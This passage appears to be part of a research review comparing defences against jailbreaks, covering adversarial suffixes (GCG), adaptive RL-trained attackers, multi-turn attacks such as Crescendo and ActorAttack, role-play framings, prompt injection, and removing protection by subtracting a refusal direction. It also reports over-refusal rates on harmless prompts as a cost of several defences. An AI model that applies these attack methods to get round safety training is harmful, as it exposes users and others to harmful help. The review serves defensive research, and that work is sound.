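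Broader coverage did help against that kind of attack. In a separate experiment, raising the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the attacks' success rate from 54% to 22%. But when the 16 prompts rarely elicited the harmful answer, attacks succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on a single effective prompt. Coverage was also not enough on its own, since random alterations still succeeded 88% of the time when training left out the vector attacks. DAT also reduced the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered from 66.0% to 46.4%.

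Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. If the loss never exceeds M, and the distribution of generated prompts differs from that of natural ones by at most ε on average, then the expected loss on the two kinds of prompt differs by at most 2Mε. With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the difference is at most 0.1. The bound is useful only if ε is small, which the theorem assumes. It also applies only to the average loss over natural prompts, and an attacker can pick the worst prompt or write an unnatural one.

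Another approach is to choose better from existing attacks. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded how Mistral 7B represented each at layer 15. Attacks from different families often had similar representations despite quite different wording. The researchers reasoned that training on two such attacks is redundant. They compressed the representations to 25 dimensions and chose prompts one at a time, always taking the one farthest from those already chosen.

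They compared this with random selection by fine-tuning Mistral on each set, then counting its refusals on two benchmarks of 2,000 adversarial requests:

| Training attacks | WildJailbreak, random | WildJailbreak, by coverage | Combined attacks, random | Combined attacks, by coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 125 | 141 | 169 | 174 |
| 80 | 402 | 437 | 660 | 690 |
| 100 | 461 | 498 | 905 | 940 |

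Selection by coverage produced more refusals in all twelve comparisons, including three dataset sizes not shown here, but the difference was at most 37 refusals out of 2,000, under 2 percentage points. Doubling the number of attacks from 50 to 100 added hundreds of refusals. At least at this tiny scale, adding examples seems to help much more than choosing them by coverage. Even the best model explicitly refused only a quarter of the WildJailbreak requests.

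The overlap between attack families matters more than the small gain. It suggests that "near the training examples" should mean near in the model's representations, since an attack that looks new to a person can have a representation similar to those of the training attacks. Plots like the one Kang and colleagues used can exaggerate overlap because they reduce thousands of dimensions to two. But if the overlap is real, training on a fairly small set of attacks could protect against many others.

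### Whether a better objective could reach the knowledge

Supporters of representation training can reasonably reply that if a model recognises the harm in an unfamiliar request but doesn't act on it, the training objective may be at fault, and a better one could fix the problem without an example of every attack. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) cites earlier work showing that pretrained models can already recognise harmfulness and that alignment connects this recognition to refusal. The classifier in Any-Depth Alignment detected harmful text that the model kept writing, which also suggests a missing connection between recognition and refusal.

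Several training methods are meant to make that connection. Circuit breakers act on the harmful answer, while guided reasoning makes the model examine the request. Consistency training, as in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), trains the model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) combines contrastive training of hidden states with rewards for safe reasoning, and reports average improvements of up to 89.6% over the base models in the safety of final responses.

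The reply works only where the model already recognises the harm. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model called a persona's response extremely harmful and then gave it, so it needed a better link between judgement and answer. A model that represents a softened request almost exactly as it represents a harmless one has not made that judgement. It would have to work out the harm by reasoning, or detect it once it became obvious in its own answer. Circuit breakers rely on detecting harm in the answer, which may be why they did so well against persuasion in one study and so badly against generated prompts in another. They can stop a familiar harmful answer even when the prompt is new, but a new prompt can also lead to an answer unlike any in the training data.

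## Adversarial suffixes and attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence can stop every adversarial suffix in a benchmark and still fail against a new one. Training lowers the average loss over examples that developers collected in advance, while an attacker looks for the single worst input. If L is high when the model answers harmfully, x is a request and s is a suffix, the two problems are:

training: minimise the average of L(x) over the training examples

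attack: maximise L(x + s) over all possible suffixes s

Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. A training set can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so the model's behaviour on the rest depends on how well the training generalises. GCG uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap, so it can find weak spots without trying every suffix.

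A test reveals more about a defence when the tester searches harder for an attack that works. The easiest test to pass reuses suffixes found on another model. A harder one runs GCG on the defended model itself, and the hardest of the three also adapts the search to the defence. Nasr and colleagues point out that most papers on defences either reuse old attack prompts or run a generic algorithm such as GCG unchanged.

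### Suffixes optimised directly against a model

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested both borrowed suffixes and direct searches on 13 open models. They used GCG to search for a single suffix that would work on 25 harmful requests at once, for up to 24 hours per search. They then measured how much the suffix raised the share of harmful answers. Six of the models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had been through preference training for safety.

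Borrowed suffixes had almost no effect on these six models. A defence built on one of them could therefore pass a test with borrowed suffixes without adding any protection.

Searching for suffixes directly on the preference-trained models often worked little better. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the suffixes raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 4 percentage points. After 100 steps of the search, the rate had not risen for Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling 7B beta, but it had risen by 40 points or more for models that had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning alone.

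Most of these fine-tuned models had looked safe on ordinary tests. In the 2024 version of the paper, the researchers reported how often each model answered plain harmful requests harmfully, averaged over five benchmarks:

| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Preference training | 0.00% |
| Starling 7B beta | Preference training | 1.02% |
| DistilLlama2 7B | Fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B Chat's answers | 0.20% |
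| Saferpaca 7B | Fine-tuning with 2,000 safety examples | 2.10% |
| SelfAlign 7B | Fine-tuning on model-written answers that follow safety guidelines | 4.81% |
| Vicuna 7B | Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers | 12.02% |

DistilLlama2 learned from Llama 2 Chat's answers and refused plain requests almost as reliably, but it lacked that model's resistance to adversarial suffixes. Suffixes that worked on the fine-tuned models also worked on requests outside the original 25, including requests for hate speech, so they seem to weaken refusal in general.

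### Whether contrast explains the gap

The study's results are consistent with a benefit from contrast, since preference training compares good responses with bad ones and supervised fine-tuning does not. But the study does not isolate that benefit, because the models also differ in the amount and quality of their safety data. Several of the preference-trained models had also gone through extensive red-teaming, in which people try to break a model so that its developers can improve it.

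In one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model on a single dataset of human preferences, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO. GCG broke the DPO version as quickly as the fine-tuned one, and about as often. The researchers suspect that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work well, and they accept that data and scale may matter as well as the training method.

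Zhao and colleagues' results on Llama 3 8B support the same conclusion, since supervised training on mid-answer refusals, without any rejected responses, stopped GCG about as well as DPO did. The amount and variety of safety training probably explain more of the gap than contrast does. A controlled comparison on a larger model would be a much better test.

The preference-trained models may also be less robust than Meade and colleagues' results suggest. GCG broke Llama 2 7B Chat on between a third and two thirds of requests in tests by Mazeika and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues. Part of the difference may be that Meade and colleagues needed one suffix to work on 25 requests, which is harder than finding a separate suffix for each. Some of their searches had not converged after 24 hours, and they say they are not claiming that working suffixes don't exist. Nasr and colleagues consider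 gradient searches over text unreliable in general, so a model that withstands GCG may still fail against another kind of search.

### Circuit breakers and the lesson from image classifiers

Circuit breakers stopped nearly all GCG suffixes in the original tests, but in October 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported that an adaptive attack achieved 100% success against them on HarmBench. The researchers checked successful attacks by hand, so lenient grading is unlikely to explain the result.

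They compare this failure with the history of image classifiers, which attackers fool by making small changes to the pixels. Researchers first trained classifiers on altered images that they had prepared in advance, and the classifiers failed once attackers searched for new alterations. Repeating the search throughout training worked better:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ) ]

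Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is an image and δ is a small change to it. The inner maximum finds the worst change for the current model, and the outer minimum trains the model to withstand it. This training protects the model only against the kinds of change included in the search.

The comparison fits circuit breakers imperfectly. Nasr and colleagues classify them as training against existing attacks, but Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers and used no jailbreaks. Both methods, however, use a training set that stays the same as the model changes. The circuit-breaker loss includes no search for new ways of reaching a harmful answer, so an attacker may find them first.

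Searching for attacks during training is harder with language than with images. Pixel values vary smoothly, whereas text consists of separate tokens. A standard GCG run tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 candidates for one suffix. Image researchers can also limit the search to changes too small for a person to notice, but a jailbreak can rewrite the whole prompt. R2D2's training searched only over suffixes, which fits its weakness against reworded requests.

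The newer contrastive defences do not appear to have been tested against an attack designed around how they work. Simko and colleagues optimised suffixes and input embeddings directly against the triplet model, which is a harder test than reusing attacks developed on other models. However, they ran the suffix attacks with basic settings, and they adapted neither the suffix attacks nor the embedding attack to the triplet loss. They acknowledge that trying more settings and making more attempts could lead to high success rates.

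*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a term to circuit breakers that pushes harmful text away from boundary-safe prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The main tests used three published multi-turn attacks, none designed to defeat X-Boundary. Both defences build on circuit breakers, so the adaptive attack result against the original circuit breakers gives reason to doubt that their attack success rates would stay low in a similar test.

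### Pulling disguised requests towards plain ones

Consistency training instead builds on the refusals a model already gives to plain requests. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of this idea in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

Output consistency training uses the model's own answer to the plain request, normally a refusal, and trains the model to give the same answer to the disguised request. Activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, uses internal representations instead of answers:

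loss = average of ‖h_new(disguised request) − h_old(plain request)‖²

The vector h_old comes from a frozen copy of the original model, and h_new comes from the model in training. The average runs over all layers and the tokens that both prompts share at the end. The loss is zero when the disguised request produces the same vectors in the new model as the plain request produces in the old one.

Unlike circuit breakers, activation consistency training gives the model a specific target for each disguised request, a state in which it already refuses. This limits the method, because if a model answers the plain request, the training could teach it to answer the disguised one too. The researchers therefore kept only pairs where the model refused the plain version.

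Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching internal states could work, using sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion) as a test case. When they overwrote the activations for a prompt containing such an opinion with those for the neutral prompt, Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they overwrote only one layer, the figure was 65%, so the training covers every layer.

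Their jailbreak experiment is also a useful test of contrast. They trained DPO on the same prompts, with the answer to the plain request as the preferred response and the answer to the disguised request as the rejected one. Output consistency uses only the first of these answers. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off:

| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeeded | WildGuardTest attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
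| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Output consistency | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation consistency | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Adding the rejected answer to training did not clearly improve protection. Fewer ClearHarm attacks succeeded with DPO than with output consistency on three of the five models, and slightly more succeeded on the other two. All five models also answered fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts with DPO, although there were only 105 of those prompts and some differences were small. This comparison is better evidence about contrast than the one between Llama 2 Chat and related fine-tuned models, because both methods used the same training prompts.

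Activation consistency let through 38.1% of jailbreaks on average, compared with 5.7% for output consistency. However, all of these attacks were static, and some were of kinds used in training.

### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

Activation consistency did much better in a later study with an adaptive attacker. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applied both methods to five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. For each model, the study used about 100 harmful requests paired with jailbreak rewrites from PAIR, and 100 harmless instructions to preserve normal behaviour. A plain request and its rewrite typically share only about six tokens at the end, mainly the markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The activation loss therefore applies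 just before the model begins to reason.

To test each defended model, the researchers trained a separate attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for prompts that produced answers with high StrongREJECT scores. The attacker practised on 15 harmful requests. It then had 40 attempts at each of those and at each of 85 new requests, and a single success was enough to count the request as broken. The overall results were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

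| Model | No defence | Output consistency | Activation consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94% (87–97) | 1% (0–6) | 1% (0–6) |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% (96–100) | 30% (22–40) | 0% (0–4) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100% (96–100) | 36% (27–46) | 14% (8–22) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88% (84–92) | 57% (53–61) | 33% (29–37) |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% (91–99) | 15.3% (9–24) | 0% (0–4) |

The attacker failed on all 100 requests against Qwen3 8B despite 40 attempts at each, which is impressive. Gemma 4 E4B remained fairly easy to break, with 33 successes on 100 requests. Its intervals also look too narrow, because that count would normally give a range of about 25% to 43%.

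The split between practised and new requests shows whether the attacker had only learned to break particular requests:

| Model | Output, 15 practised | Output, 85 new | Activation, 15 practised | Activation, 85 new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0% (0–20) | 1% (0–7) | 0% (0–20) | 1% (0–7) |
| Qwen3 8B | 20% (7–45) | 31% (22–42) | 0% (0–20) | 0% (0–4) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60% (36–80) | 31% (22–42) | 0% (0–20) | 14% (8–24) |
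| Gemma 4 E4B | 53% (30–75) | 58% (47–68) | 47% (25–70) | 30% (21–41) |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 67% (42–85) | 6% (3–13) | 0% (0–20) | 0% (0–4) |

Most of these differences could be chance, because the attacker practised on only 15 requests. The clear exception is Phi-4-reasoning with output consistency, where practice raised the attacker's success rate from 6% to 67%. Testing that defence only on new requests would have made it look much stronger than it was.

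The attacker adapted to the defence, but its attacks were not of a new kind, because it started from examples produced by PAIR, the method that also supplied the training pairs. The result therefore shows that activation consistency trained on reworded requests can withstand a determined search among other reworded requests. The attacker was also fairly small, at 7 billion parameters, and was trained with about 1,800 attempts, so a better-funded attacker might do better.

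Shah and colleagues got much weaker results for prompt injection, where hostile instructions hide in text that the model reads. With activation consistency, Qwen3 8B followed 0.7% of static injections in one benchmark and Gemma 4 E4B followed 2.0%, but attackers trained against these models, with eight attempts per task, succeeded on 59.3% of tasks for Qwen and at least 96% for Gemma. Eight independent attempts at the static rates would have succeeded on about 5% and 15% of tasks, so most of the increase came from adapting the attack. For GPT-OSS 20B, the ranking of the two defences reversed when the attacker adapted. Static injections succeeded 27.6% of the time with output consistency and 39.3% with activation consistency, while the trained attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time with output consistency and 37.0% with activation consistency.

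Activation consistency may work better because the model is already set to refuse before the chain of thought begins. The researchers replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning from the undefended models that favoured complying. Models with activation consistency still refused at least 98% of the time, while most models with output consistency followed the supplied reasoning. Qwen3 8B refused all 82 prompts even when the researchers also supplied the first sentence of a compliant answer.

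This resembles the prefilling attack that defeats shallow alignment, but the defence trains only a few tokens before the answer. The likely explanation is that the model can still use its altered representation of the prompt as it writes each later token.

The training that gave this protection also lowered the models' accuracy on MMLU. Qwen3 8B fell from 80.3% to 75.0% with activation consistency and to 79.3% with output consistency. GPT-OSS 20B fell from 83.1% to 75.2% and 80.7%, respectively. MMLU doesn't measure over-refusal, so some of the protection could come from the models being more cautious in general.

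Much of the defence also appears to lie along a single direction in the model's activations. Shah and colleagues made the undefended Qwen3 8B refuse jailbreaks by adding this direction, and made the defended version mostly comply again by subtracting it. Someone with the weights could therefore undo much of the protection, and might also be able to search for inputs that have the same effect. Shah and colleagues did not test gradient-based attacks, so it is unknown whether activation consistency stops adversarial suffixes optimised against it.

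## Role-play and multi-turn conversations

An adversarial suffix leaves the harmful request in plain view, so a model that can detect explicit requests can refuse them regardless of the text that follows. Role-play and multi-turn attacks hide the request. A role-play prompt can closely resemble something a real novelist might ask for, and each message in a multi-turn attack can look harmless by itself.

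Multi-turn conversations make the refusal boundary harder to place, because a model has to answer legitimate questions about drugs, weapons and fraud yet refuse when someone combines such questions to get harmful help. A developer who only moves the boundary to stop more of these conversations will also block more legitimate questions. Contrastive training should help if its loss teaches the model to tell the two apart more precisely. But developers usually change the training data along with the loss, so the data may account for most of the improvement.

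### The same answer after different conversations

The case for circuit breakers depends on a harmful answer looking much the same inside the model whatever prompted it. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and builds on the model's own replies. An automated version, run 20 times for each of ten harmful goals, succeeded 64.2% of the time against Llama 3 8B and 54.2% against the public version with circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had reported an average attack success rate of 3.8% against circuit breakers in their own tests, none of which used multi-turn conversations.

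Circuit breakers did better in the multi-turn tests by Zhao and colleagues, who used different attacks and a model they had trained themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their attacker up to ten turns and let it back up and retry ten times, which probably explains part of the gap.

To see why the defence failed, the researchers took the final harmful answers from five successful jailbreak conversations, kept their wording fixed, and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model saw. A small classifier, trained on harmful and harmless answers to single prompts, then labelled each token of the answer using the model's internal representation of it. The classifier generally labelled fewer tokens as harmful when the model saw more of the conversation, and the largest drop usually came from adding one earlier turn. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request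 for the same content, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose again.

The number of turns doesn't seem to matter in itself. Putting the whole conversation into a single user message gave nearly the same result, so the effect comes from the preceding text. Hiding the model's own earlier replies raised the share of harmful responses in some conversations and barely changed it in others.

The experiment used only five conversations, which the researchers chose because the attack had worked. The classifier's training data also contained no conversations, so it may have reacted to some difference other than harm, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the experiment shows a gap in the argument for circuit breakers. An attacker who wants a particular harmful answer can't change that answer but can change the text before it, and the model's representation of the answer depends on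 both.

### How X-Boundary works

X-Boundary, the defence by Lu and colleagues, is a direct attempt to stop multi-turn attacks without making the model refuse harmless questions. It keeps the two circuit-breaker losses, here called the erase loss (for harmful text) and the retain loss (for text that the model should go on handling as before), and adds a third:

separation loss = max(0, cos(r_new, b_old))

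The vector r_new is the trained model's representation of a refusal of a harmful request, and b_old is the frozen original model's representation of a boundary-safe prompt and its helpful answer. Training pushes the angle between the two vectors towards 90 degrees.

The separation loss doesn't include harmful text. Lu and colleagues expect the other two losses to move most harmful text to where the refusals are, so that pushing refusals away from boundary-safe text pushes harmful text away too. This is plausible, but the erase loss doesn't specify where harmful text should go. The retain set also includes refusals, so the retain loss holds them in place while the separation loss pushes them away.

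As with circuit breakers, the weights on the losses change during training. Over the 180 steps for Llama 3 8B, the weight on erasing and separating fell from 10 to 4, and the weight on retaining rose from 0 to 6.

The harmful examples came from the single-turn data that Zou and colleagues had used and from SafeMTData, a set of 1,680 conversations made with ActorAttack. This attack approaches a harmful subject through people and things connected to it. Some of the X-Boundary researchers had also developed ActorAttack, and they used it as one of their three main tests. That test was therefore in-distribution, although the researchers had filtered the training data to avoid overlap with HarmBench's requests.

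Lu and colleagues collected harmful answers by putting the questions from SafeMTData to a DeepSeek chat model and keeping the replies that HarmBench's judge marked as harmful. For circuit breakers, they paired each reply with the plain, single-turn version of the request, and X-Boundary reused these pairs. The "multi-turn data" therefore contained the answers that a multi-turn attack produces, but not the conversations that led to them.

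The boundary-safe examples pair up to 500 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, with helpful answers written by GPT-4o.

### Results on Llama 3 8B

Lu and colleagues compared X-Boundary with four other methods that also used SafeMTData. Besides ActorAttack and Crescendo, they tested RedQueen, in which the user claims to be trying to prevent the harm. The last two columns give the share of harmless prompts the model refused on XSTest and on PHTest, a machine-generated set of the same kind.

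| Training | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | XSTest refused | PHTest refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 58.5% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 6.8% | 13.7% |
| Supervised refusals | 19.5% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 27.2% | 57.3% |
| DPO | 17.5% | 5.0% | 14.0% | 20.0% | 41.0% |
| Gradient ascent on harmful answers | 38.5% | 1.5% | 12.0% | 10.8% | 35.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 23.6% | 52.0% |
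| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 8.4% | 28.7% |

X-Boundary and circuit breakers trained on the same harmful data both reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 58.5% to 16.5%. Supervised refusals and DPO came within three percentage points of that rate. X-Boundary's advantage is that it refused far fewer harmless prompts than the other methods that did this well against ActorAttack.

The methods did not perform similarly on every model. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, ActorAttack succeeded 52.0% of the time after supervised training on refusals and 54.5% after DPO, compared with 23.5% after circuit breakers and 25.0% after X-Boundary. Mistral 7B showed a similar gap. Acting on the model's representations, as circuit breakers and X-Boundary do, therefore seems to have helped, though both methods were also trained on the extra single-turn data from Zou and colleagues.

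Comparing supervised refusal training with DPO also tests the effect of contrast, because only DPO trains on the harmful answer as well as the refusal. Across four models and three attacks, supervised training stopped more attacks than DPO in ten of twelve comparisons. DPO refused fewer harmless prompts on all four models in all four over-refusal tests. So contrast reduced over-refusal but did not make the models more resistant to attacks. However, supervised training used a learning rate 50 times higher, which may have made those models more likely to refuse.

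### What the ablation shows

In an ablation, researchers train several versions of a model that each include or leave out one component. Lu and colleagues added the parts of X-Boundary one at a time to Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Training | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | XSTest refused | PHTest refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 76.0% | 39.5% | 62.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Single-turn harmful data | 63.0% | 11.5% | 30.0% | 9.2% | 14.7% |
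| Plus multi-turn data | 15.5% | 5.5% | 12.0% | 20.4% | 43.7% |
| Plus boundary-safe data | 15.5% | 7.0% | 16.0% | 18.0% | 25.0% |
| Plus separation loss | 17.5% | 7.5% | 16.0% | 10.4% | 15.0% |

Training on single-turn data gave considerable protection against multi-turn attacks, though the training included none. Crescendo's success rate halved and RedQueen's fell by more than two thirds, which supports the view that separation generalises. But ActorAttack's success rate fell only from 76.0% to 63.0%.

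Adding data made with ActorAttack cut that attack's success rate by another 47.5 points, as expected if protection follows the training data. But it also lowered Crescendo's success rate from 30.0% to 12.0% and RedQueen's from 11.5% to 5.5%, although neither attack was used to make the data. Training on one multi-turn attack therefore also helped against the other two, though less.

This worked without training on the conversations themselves. Answers to gradual approaches may differ from answers to blunt requests, for example by presenting the harmful material as history or general explanation. If the original circuit-breaker data contained few answers like that, adding some would fill the gap. In that case, Zou and colleagues were right that developers can train on outputs instead of attacks, but the outputs have to include the styles that different attacks produce.

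The separation loss did not reduce attack success further. ActorAttack's success rate rose by two points, or about four conversations if the test had 200, as the half-point steps in the results suggest. But over-refusal fell from 18.0% to 10.4% on XSTest and from 25.0% to 15.0% on PHTest. The XSTest result is especially useful because people wrote those prompts, while the boundary-safe training data was machine-generated. Adding that data without the separation loss had barely reduced over-refusal on XSTest.

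The ablation on Llama 3 8B gave similar results, but on Mistral 7B the separation loss also improved resistance. Adding boundary-safe data to Mistral's training raised RedQueen's success rate from 11.5% to 30.0%, and adding the separation loss lowered it to 13.5%. RedQueen's users claim to want to prevent harm, so their questions may resemble the boundary-safe prompts that the model was learning to answer. In another experiment, training on 500 boundary-safe examples without the separation loss removed nearly all of the protection against multi-turn attacks. On some models, then, the separation loss lets developers train on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones without losing the protection that the harmful data provided.

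### Reasoning models

Two reasoning models gave the separation loss its most favourable result. Lu and colleagues trained small Llama and Qwen models that had learned to reason from the answers of DeepSeek's R1, and measured these attack success rates:

| Model and training | Plain requests | ActorAttack | RedQueen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 55.4% | 83.5% | 58.5% |
| With circuit breakers | 52.8% | 77.5% | 55.0% |
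| With X-Boundary | 13.3% | 34.0% | 27.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 60.4% | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| With circuit breakers | 57.9% | 54.0% | 55.5% |
| With X-Boundary | 20.8% | 43.5% | 36.0% |

Circuit breakers barely helped, except against ActorAttack on the Qwen model. X-Boundary helped in every test, though attacks in conversations still succeeded between a quarter and a half of the time.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may organise their representations differently, and that X-Boundary is easier to train. They support the second point with a theorem. If representations fall into clusters of radius at most Δ, two random samples differ by at most 48Δ on average, as long as the samples are not too large. Tighter clusters should therefore make learning faster. In practice, X-Boundary's training loss reached a chosen threshold 26% sooner on the ordinary Llama 3 8B model and 18%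 sooner on Qwen 2.5 7B. The theorem is about learning speed and gives no guarantee about attacks whose representations fall outside the clusters.

A simpler explanation is that the circuit-breaker training had little effect on these models. It hardly reduced compliance even with plain harmful requests, although it handles those well on ordinary models, so different settings might have worked much better. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the ablation on these models, so it is unclear whether the boundary-safe data or the separation loss made the difference. The over-refusal results also need checking, because the published figures for X-Boundary are identical for both models on all four tests.

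### Multi-turn attacks from other researchers

An independent test suggests that X-Boundary's protection extends beyond the attacks its developers chose. For *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several language models to generate multi-turn attacks and collected 10,389 of them. On Llama 3.1 8B, X-Boundary reduced the attacks' success rate from 62.1% to 18.1%, close to its result against ActorAttack on the older Llama 3. Some of the seed material came from RedQueen, but the pipeline that generated most of the conversations was new.

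With X-Boundary or a second defence in place, attacks involving cyber intrusion, fraud and weapons succeeded least often. Attacks seeking advice in high-risk regulated fields, which make up about a quarter of the benchmark, were among the most successful. The training data may have covered such advice poorly, or judges and developers may disagree about which advice is harmful.

Song and colleagues wrote all the user's messages in advance, so the attacker could not react to X-Boundary's replies. That matters a great deal in a conversation, where a person who is refused can try another approach. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *X-Teaming* that fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData greatly reduced the success of ActorAttack and Crescendo but gave no protection against a more varied attack that adapts to the model's replies. They tested supervised fine-tuning rather than X-Boundary,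 but the data came from the same source. Attacks written by people were also the hardest for ShallowDefend to stop.

### On-policy consistency training

For role-play, consistency training offers a different kind of contrast. It compares two prompts, one plain and one disguised, where X-Boundary compares two kinds of text. Output consistency training relies on refusals prepared in advance. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (May 2026) instead has the model write a new answer to the disguised request at each step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores every token of that answer:

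penalty = log P_new(token | disguised request) − log P_old(token | plain request)

Both probabilities also depend on the answer so far. Suppose the model in training gives an agreeable opening word a probability of 0.6, and the frozen copy gives it 0.001. The penalty is about 6.4, and training makes the word less likely. If the model in training gives a refusal word a probability of 0.3 and the frozen copy gives it 0.9, the penalty is about −1.1, and training makes the word more likely. The sum of these penalties over an answer, averaged over the trained model's own answers, is the KL divergence between the two models' responses.

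The model gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes, which is an advantage over training on prepared answers. If it begins to play along with a story, it receives feedback on every word of that attempt, whereas a fixed refusal only shows it what it should have written.

The researchers used 100 harmful requests for training, each with a jailbreak version. On attacks prepared in advance, both kinds of consistency training brought success rates to about 4% or less. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning against each defended model, with 40 attempts per request, produced clearer differences:

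| Model | No defence | Output consistency | On-policy consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These are strong results against a persistent attacker, although zero successes on 83 requests is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Although the requests were new, all the training and test jailbreaks were role-play or scenario prompts in the style of PAIR, and the adaptive attacker started from examples in the same pool. PAIR writes a separate scene for each request, so the models had to handle some variety, but the experiment did not test a kind of framing absent from training.

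The training also did more damage than the paper's title implies. With on-policy training, Qwen3 8B fell from 57.1% to 37.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 80.8% to 59.2% on a set of mathematics problems. The other two models kept most of their ability on both tests. Output consistency did worse overall. It reduced GPT-OSS 20B to 3.5% on the science questions, so the model had largely stopped working when it showed perfect resistance to attack.

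### Tests that hold out a whole framing

A better test would train a model on some framings and attack it with others. A small informal experiment in 2026 did this, using a form of activation consistency training on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It trained the model on a single framing, in which the user claims to be writing a novel. The model then also refused harmful requests more often when the user claimed to be a screenwriter adapting a novel. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals helped less and made the model refuse more harmless prompts. These framings are very similar, so the result supports only transfer between closely related ones.

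*AttentionSwitch* provides a harder test by holding out whole families of attack from training. The defence rejected an average of 97.18% of attacks when trained only on harmful requests with GCG suffixes, and 98.32% when trained only on hand-written jailbreak templates. These averages include the family used in training, but they are too high for the defence to have failed completely on another major family. It refused about 11% of harmless prompts in both cases. None of the attacks adapted to the defence, so the results show good transfer between known families but not resistance to an attacker who targets this defence specifically.

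The guided-reasoning model from *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, trained only on plain harmful requests, likewise blocked most jailbreak prompts from the web but often failed against PAIR. A defence can therefore block well-known personas it never trained on and still fail when another model keeps writing new scenarios for each request.

Transfer may be this uneven partly because new jailbreaks reuse old techniques. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, broke known attacks down into a small set of skills and found that combinations of these skills could explain most of the attacks they had held out. They then trained models on many different combinations, which improved resistance to unseen jailbreaks. If they are right, a new story built from familiar techniques is a fairly easy test, and researchers need to hold out the technique as well as the story to find out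 whether a defence generalises.

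## Harmful requests in other languages

Translating a harmful request changes its words but not its meaning. A model should therefore refuse the translation if it has learned to refuse harmful meanings, but not if it has learned to refuse only English phrases. This test matters in practice because most safety data are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively English.

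Safety training in one language may carry over to others, because models seem to process many languages partly through shared internal features. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) traced the features that lead to a model's answers and found evidence for a representation space shared across languages. If a request for a bomb recipe activates the same features in French as in English, training on the English version should affect how the model responds to both.

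Contrastive safety training may fail in languages that are rare in the training data, because a model may encode them too poorly to detect harm. *Minionese* (2026) distinguishes between failing to detect the harm and detecting it with a signal too weak to cause a refusal. Contrastive training could plausibly strengthen a weak signal, but it would help little if the model represents harmful and harmless requests in a language almost identically.

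Some models seem to recognise harm in a way that is shared across languages, then respond to it separately in each one. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. In the middle of the network, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language tested. Near the output, the overlap fell to between zero and two. This is only a correlation, but it suggests how refusal could fail in one language while working in another.

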